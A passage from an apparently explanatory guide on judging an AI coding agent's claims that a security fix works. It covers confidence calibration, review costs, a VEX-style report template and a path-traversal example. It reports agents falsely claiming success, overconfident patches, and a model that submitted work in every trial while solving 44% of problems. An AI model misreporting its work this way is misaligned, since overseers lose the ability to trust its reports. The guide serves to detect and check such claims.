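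Platt scaling is the simple formula that rescaled GPT's estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study. It estimates only two numbers, so it can work with one or two hundred results. Isotonic regression can follow a more irregular pattern but needs more data, or it will fit chance variation. Even the 60% in the table, which is based on 120 claims, has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The user should also set aside some results to test the correction on claims that weren't used to fit it.

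Neither method helps identify the false claims in this record. After the correction, no claim has a confidence above 60%, so the user now knows that none is safe to accept without a review when a $20,000 loss is at stake.

A correction can also go out of date. If a new version of the model is right 90% of the time when it states 95% confidence, the old curve still gives 60%, and the user does needless reviews. Overestimating security is more dangerous. In the study by Siddiq and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was much more confident in its patches for larger projects than in its single programs, although about the same share of each was secure. Any curve that rises with stated confidence would have wrongly rated the patches as more likely to be secure.

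Advani measured how well a related tool transfers, a simple classifier that spotted false claims of success from the words in a transcript. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on new tasks of familiar kinds, but only about 0.69 when it was trained on airline jobs and tested on retail jobs, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new kind of work brought the AUROC back to between 0.79 and 0.83. Moving from 2024 models to 2026 models also reduced accuracy. A user who relies on a correction should therefore keep reviewing a small random sample of accepted claims, and refit the correction whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of work changes.

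### Does checking use up the time saved?

If every assurance needs a review, an agent that finishes a job in minutes may save no time. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, Copilot cut the average time for the simpler task from 26 minutes to 14, and for the harder one from 62 to 23. A 20-minute security review would take longer than the 12 minutes saved on the simpler task and use up about half of the 39 minutes saved on the harder one.

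However, the developers who worked without Copilot also wrote insecure code, so their work needed the same review. Only the extra checking that AI work needs counts against the agent, and cloud configurations may need quite a lot of it. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) scanned 1,196 infrastructure templates from 12 model set-ups and 634 written by people. Among templates of similar size, the AI-written ones had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many scanner findings per resource. About half of the prompts asked for an insecure setting, but with those prompts excluded, every set-up still had at least 2.4 times as many. In the largest templates the difference could have been due to chance, and a scanner finding isn't always a real weakness.

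Agents also produce more work than people can read, but reviewing only the claims with low stated confidence would miss any false claims given high confidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, an ordinary reviewing agent gave 72% of the failed patches a confidence of at least 70%. The bug-finding prompt lowered this share only to 45%.

When a necessary review costs more than the agent saves, that is no reason to believe the assurance. Either the work wasn't suitable for the agent or the check is too expensive, and often the check can be made cheaper. An automated test that costs cents can reject many bad patches before an engineer sees them, and the engineer's review takes less time if the agent's report shows where to look.

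### A report that someone can check

Besides a scoped claim and its evidence, a usable report needs to state what the agent did not check, the date or event after which the claim expires, and who can verify it. In the invented example below, customers download invoices from a billing website. An attacker could type another file's path into the web address and read, for instance, a file of passwords. The agent originally wrote, "The file-download vulnerability is fixed."

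The last column compares the report with VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), the standard format software suppliers use to state whether a known vulnerability affects a product.

| Field | Example | Nearest equivalent in VEX |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped claim | In version 3.2.1, a logged-in customer can't use the download page to read files outside `/invoices` | Product, vulnerability and status |
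| Evidence | A request for `/config/passwords.txt` returned the file in 3.2.0 and an error in 3.2.1; log attached | A justification, but only for "not affected" |
| Not checked | Other ways of writing the path; links inside the folder; the live server | None |
| Expiry | The next change to the download code or server settings, or 90 days | The date of the statement, but no expiry |
| Who can verify | Anyone with a test account can repeat the request; a security engineer should read the patch | The author, but no independent verifier |

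VEX has four statuses: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". A supplier who chooses "not affected" has to explain why, usually with one of five standard justifications. The vulnerable component may be missing from the product, or the component may be there without the vulnerable code. The product may never run that code, an attacker may be unable to control it, or an existing protection may block the attack. Each is a specific claim that someone else can test, so the list is a good model for an agent's assurances.

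A VEX status of "fixed" needs no justification, so it can come with no more evidence than an agent's verbal assurance. VEX also covers only known vulnerabilities and has no status for "I searched and found no issues". It does have "under investigation", which gives a supplier or an agent a standard way to withhold judgment. Some security tools hide alerts about products that are marked "not affected" in VEX, so a false statement can hide a correct warning. An agent could draft VEX statements, but a person or a separate test should confirm them before any tool acts on them.

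Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies a similar rule to all agent work. An agent's report can mark a result as ready for checking, but only independent evidence can mark the job as complete. Jarmak includes results in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the problems. The verdict of a check should also record the versions of the work, the checker and the environment it applies to.

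Agents may make fewer false claims when their work can be checked independently. False claims made up almost half of all failures in two of Advani's three kinds of customer service, but 3% in the third, where the simulated customer could check the result. Only the third kind allowed this check, so something else about it could explain the difference.

The evidence field can create unwarranted trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, but also one in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. A long log that nobody opens could raise trust in the same way, so the evidence should be short and easy to repeat, like the single request in the example.

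### One claimed fix, from sentence to decision

If the agent states 95% confidence in the download fix and the team's records are the ones in the earlier table, the corrected chance that the claim is true is 60%.

For $20, somebody can spend a few minutes testing the items under "Not checked". They might try `/invoices/../config/passwords.txt`, the same path with the dots encoded, and a link inside the folder that points outside it. If the agent checked only that paths begin with `/invoices`, as Codex did with `/safedir`, the first request would return the passwords. The claim would then be false, and the work would go back to the agent.

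Suppose these variants expose 90% of bad fixes and never reject a good one. If all of them fail, the chance that the fix is good, by the formula for a clean report, is $0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1)$, or about 94%.

The team can now compare the average cost of each choice, counting tests, $200 reviews and losses from false claims. The calculation assumes that a review finds every remaining mistake, and it leaves out the cost of repairs.

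| Loss if the claim is false | Accept now | Test, then accept | Test, then review | Review at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40, a demonstration site with invented data | **$16** | $22 | $148 | $200 |
| $2,000, a site with little private data | $800 | **$100** | $148 | $200 |
| $20,000, the live billing site | $8,000 | $820 | **$148** | $200 |

Testing before a review costs less than reviewing immediately, because 36% of the claims fail the test and never reach the engineer. The middle row depends on what share of the bad fixes the variants expose. If they exposed only half, testing and then accepting would cost $420 on average, while testing and then reviewing would cost $180, so the team should ask for the review there as well.

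For the live billing site, the team tests the fix, then sends it to a security engineer with the agent's report and the results for each variant. The engineer checks that the code finds the file a path actually leads to before comparing its location with `/invoices`, and that the live server runs version 3.2.1. If both are true, the team can accept the claim for that version until the download code or the server settings change.
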